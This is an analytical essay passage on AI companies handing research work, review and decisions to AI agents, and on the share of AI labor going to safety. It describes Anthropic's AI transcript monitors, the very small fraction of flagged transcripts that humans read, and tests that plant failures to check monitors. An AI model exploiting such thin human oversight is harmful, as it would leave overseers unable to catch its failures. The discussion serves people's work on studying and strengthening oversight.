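Pistillo and colleagues think measures like these risk capturing quantity rather than quality, and that they are already near their maximum or soon will be. The companies also choose what to measure and when to publish it. The most thorough outside check so far is METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, published in November 2026. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models only about twice as fast, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

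These numbers can both be right, because people may become much faster at tasks that were never slowing the research down. But staff estimates are a poor guide to how much AI labor achieves. In a review published in May, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's own research had also shown that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such surveys.

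### Work, review and decisions

Pistillo and colleagues use "handoff" to mean the gradual delegation of AI research to agents inside AI companies, and divide it into three stages. In the first, agents do the work, such as writing research code and preparing training data. In the second, agents review other agents' work. In the third, they make decisions. The stages overlap, and the first is nearly complete.

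Anthropic has also delegated most of its transcript review to AI. Its monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million, so people read at most one in a million. That may be enough if the monitors are good at finding the transcripts that matter. Apollo Research has tested monitors at both Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures for them to catch, but neither company has published a similar test of the people who read the flagged transcripts. Those people could also fall behind. At 50 a week, they would take almost two years to review 5,000 flags from a single incident, although a company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency.

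Pistillo and colleagues find that decisions are the least delegated of the three. They distinguish setting direction (choosing research questions and experiments) from authorisation (approving serious or hard-to-reverse steps, such as deploying a model or weakening the monitoring of agents). People still set the broad directions and make the consequential go/no-go decisions.

In their executive summary, they go further and infer from the 26% figure that companies increasingly hand off decisions about safety and deployment. The figure doesn't show this, because people still approve the results of work that Claude leads. An Anthropic project is better evidence of a change, since agents designed every experiment and people contributed little except the overall direction. But designing experiments is far from deciding whether to release a model.

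### How advice can become a decision

A company could delegate its decisions to AI without choosing to. Suppose a chief executive keeps the formal authority to resume a training run, while an AI adviser gathers the evidence, drafts the options and recommends one. If the executive approves whatever the adviser recommends, the adviser is making the decision. Pistillo and colleagues argue that people tend to approve what their agents propose, and cite the Anthropic trial in which analysts usually followed their agent's preference. An executive with more experience and more to lose than those analysts might resist better, but would probably have less time to think about each choice.

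Speeding up the rest of a project increases the time pressure on the executive who has to make the decision. Suppose a project takes nine days of work and one day of deciding. If agents cut the work to one day, deciding goes from a tenth of the total time to half of it, and becomes the obvious step to speed up. The company might ask for shorter memos, then for a single recommendation, then let proposals go ahead unless someone objects, and none of these changes would look like a transfer of authority to an AI system.

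Pistillo and colleagues suggest measuring this by planting flawed proposals among the real ones and recording how many of the flawed ones people reject. American airport security similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. The test would work well for some failures of strategic advice, such as a false claim about a competitor or the omission of a large cost, because these are easy to plant. Planting a bad strategy is harder, because whoever designs the test has to know that the strategy is bad. Executives who suspect a test would also read more carefully than usual, so the results would probably overstate how well they normally catch flaws.

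They would also have companies list the decisions that only people may authorise. Anthropic is considering human approval for "certain decisions" as agents take on more research, but hasn't specified which. Because it publishes automation levels only as totals, outsiders can't tell how much of a particular kind of work Claude does, such as advising on where to commit a large amount of compute.

### The share that goes to safety

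Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the companies had made no quantitative claims about how much of their AI or human labor would go to safety. Her example of 100 safety workers in 100,000, or 0.1%, is a guess about a future company under competitive pressure, not an estimate of what any company does now. At that rate, 30 of Anthropic's 30,000 agents would work on safety. Cotra pointed out that even 100 might be more safety workers than the company had before, so a company could truthfully announce rapid growth in safety research while safety's share of its labor stayed tiny.

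She would like honest reports of how much human labor, internal AI use, and fine-tuning effort companies devote to safety and to capabilities. She also hopes that companies will raise the safety share gradually, because large corporations are bad at sudden changes. Raising it from 0.1% to half of all AI labor during crunch time would be a 500-fold increase, and a company that had not planned for it might spend much of the available time arguing about whether to do it.

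The best-known numerical promise is still OpenAI's 2023 offer to give its Superalignment team 20% of the compute it had secured to date. According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI never came near delivering it. The wording would have been a problem even if OpenAI had kept the promise, because a fixed quantity of compute becomes a smaller share as the company grows. If a company has secured 100 units, uses 100 in the first year, and doubles its use every year, it will use 1,500 units over four years. The promised 20 units are 1.3% of that total.

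No leading company appears to have published a minimum share of AI labor for safety since Cotra's interview. The closest steps are Anthropic's, which its chief executive announced on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The most prominent is a delay to its next training run, reported in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The delay is at least six weeks, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others. This is a substantial change in staffing and schedule, but it doesn't set how many agents or how much compute those people will have.

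Another step directly concerns AI labor. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, though it may use it for alignment, security and other safety work. If the company trained such a model every four months, safety researchers would have this advantage about 12% of the time. But the rule doesn't require Anthropic to run any agents on safety work during those two weeks, and capabilities researchers can keep using the previous model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post, objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety, and that outsiders can't confirm the delay to the training run because they never saw its original date.

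The day after the announcement, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, still called the companies' plans for using AI to speed up safety research "nebulous". Lifland works at the AI Futures Project and wants a much longer slowdown than Anthropic does, so he is not neutral. But the companies could easily prove him wrong by publishing what share of their AI labor goes to safety research.

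### Why nobody can check the share

METR might have provided such a number, because its assessment of Anthropic was originally going to verify how much compute the company devoted to safety. Pistillo and colleagues report that this part was dropped midway. METR did see much other data, including spending on AI agents over time. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as writing that, in the public version of a roughly 100-page report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

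Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, and he promised a report with the company's own analysis. His argument is a good reason to hide the methods behind a speed-up, but a much weaker one for hiding a single percentage for safety, which would help competitors little.

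In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute and that independent auditors check the disclosures. Companies would then shift compute away from capabilities research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
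| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

*Larsen and Dean's illustration, not data from a company. The percentages don't add up to exactly 100.*

Most of the compute taken from capabilities research goes to customers in this example, so slowing AI down and increasing safety work are partly separate choices. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models the reverse case, in which a company takes extra safety compute from customers and leaves capabilities research alone. In one version of the model, doing this early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Also cutting capabilities research lowers that chance by less than one more percentage point, even under the best rule Gan tested. The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions about how much safety research achieves. Gan also finds that committing a constant share of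 compute to safety research before anyone knows how well it will work has little downside, unless that research also makes AI more capable. If that is right, uncertainty about which safety work will succeed is a weak excuse for refusing to name a share.

A binding share could still have bad effects. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped come up with policies like Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause, explained that the old commitments had pressured the company to underplay its models' abilities in internal assessments. A company that had to devote 20% of its AI labor to safety would be under similar pressure to count borderline work as safety, such as making models better at following instructions. An auditor would face the same problem of defining safety work that Cotra raised about a legal minimum.

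The division among the six uses is even harder to see. Control probably gets a lot of AI labor, since monitors at Anthropic read tens of millions of transcripts a week. For cybersecurity, Mathur reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that Claude is helping to write replacements for outside software. In alignment research, agents build test environments and summarise the results. The figures count different things, so they can't be converted into shares of AI labor.

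There are no comparable counts for governance support, strategic advice or collective epistemics, though companies may still use AI for them. A manager who asks Claude whether to delay a release is getting strategic advice, but the company would probably record it as ordinary office work, if it recorded it at all. Audited disclosures like those Larsen and Dean propose wouldn't help much, because their categories don't include advice. The epistemic uses may be less visible partly because of what companies choose to count.

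### From salaries to computing

Funders outside the companies also have to choose how to divide their spending between people and AI. In 2025, Cotra said that more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money paid for salaries. She thought that within a few years most of it might go to AI systems or to renting chips to run them. Open Philanthropy was already buying AI subscriptions and credits for many grantees. Cotra suggested tracking this spending separately to see whether it was growing as fast as AI's abilities.

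At the $4 an hour it cost to run each of Chen and colleagues' agents, $100,000 would buy 25,000 hours of work. But somebody would have to choose the tasks and check the results, so a grantee that replaced every salary with computing would produce a lot of work that nobody had checked.

Cotra imagined AI systems doing "a similar distribution of activities" to the people funders pay now. A funder that followed this literally would divide AI labor according to its present priorities. If 2% of its grants went to epistemic tools, 2% of its computing would too, even if AI had become much better at some uses than at others. Separate accounts for each use would at least make this visible.

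She also described several reasons why a funder might move too slowly:

- A grant proposal at Open Philanthropy usually started with a fairly junior employee and could pass through as many as four layers of approval. Nobody would want to rely on that process for a billion-dollar purchase of AI labor.
- If AI were excellent at mathematics but poor at making grants, the funder's own staff might not notice how useful it had become elsewhere.
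- Companies might keep their best systems to themselves, or charge far more for them because they had their own uses for the chips. Cotra thought a funder could protect itself against high prices by owning chips or shares in chip companies, though it would still need a deal to get access to the latest models.

Wiblin added that donors might hesitate for fear of spending $10 billion on a false alarm. This problem is becoming less hypothetical. In November 2026 Cotra, by then at METR, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, although Anthropic had announced only that it might cross it soon.

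Funding specifically for epistemic tools is much harder to trace than funding for technical safety, and there doesn't seem to be a public total. The Future of Life Foundation, a non-profit that starts and supports new projects, ran a fellowship in 2025 for people working on AI tools for human reasoning. A fellowship mainly pays for human time, which makes sense while nobody is sure what to build, but it isn't evidence that anyone is devoting much AI labor to using such tools.

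Most commercial spending on epistemic tools also falls outside grants. The owners of the AIA Forecaster, FutureSearch's forecasts and the largest AI writer of Community Notes fund them for reasons largely unrelated to AI safety. A funder may therefore achieve more by adapting such tools for regulators or the public than by paying for another forecasting system.

### Whether the people who decide use the tools

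A good AI adviser is useless if decision-makers ignore it. In a hypothetical example, one adviser improves half of the decisions it works on, but leaders consult it on only 2% of their decisions, so it improves 1% of the total. A weaker adviser improves only a tenth of the decisions it works on, but leaders consult it on half of their decisions, so it improves 5%. A funder that compared only the quality of their advice would choose the first adviser, even though the second improves more decisions.

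The idle time in Anthropic's figures suggests how this might happen even inside an AI company. If Claude sessions spend most of their time waiting for people, running more of them won't help unless those people respond faster or the agents need them less. Strategic advice needs the attention of senior people, who have especially little to spare and can't hand a decision to a junior colleague as easily as a piece of code.

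Whether people trust an assessment can matter as much as its quality. thezvi observes that people inside the companies had long been warning of rapid acceleration, yet METR's report still led many observers to expect powerful AI sooner. METR's team had not expected to find a substantial speed-up. Outsiders had reason to discount warnings from companies that benefit from making their technology seem powerful, but less reason to discount an independent investigation. People would probably be just as suspicious of an AI forecaster built by the company whose models it assessed.

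Some leaders will understand the advice and reject it anyway. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown, while Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. More accurate forecasts might narrow such disputes, but people also disagree about how to weigh safety against profits and competition with China.

Funders could also support adoption of the tools, for example by paying for someone in a ministry to turn officials' questions into forecasts and record whether the answers changed anything. They would have to be careful about how they made the tools convenient, because a busy minister is more likely to use an adviser that gives one clear recommendation than one that gives three options with their uncertainties, but a single recommendation is also easier to approve without thinking.
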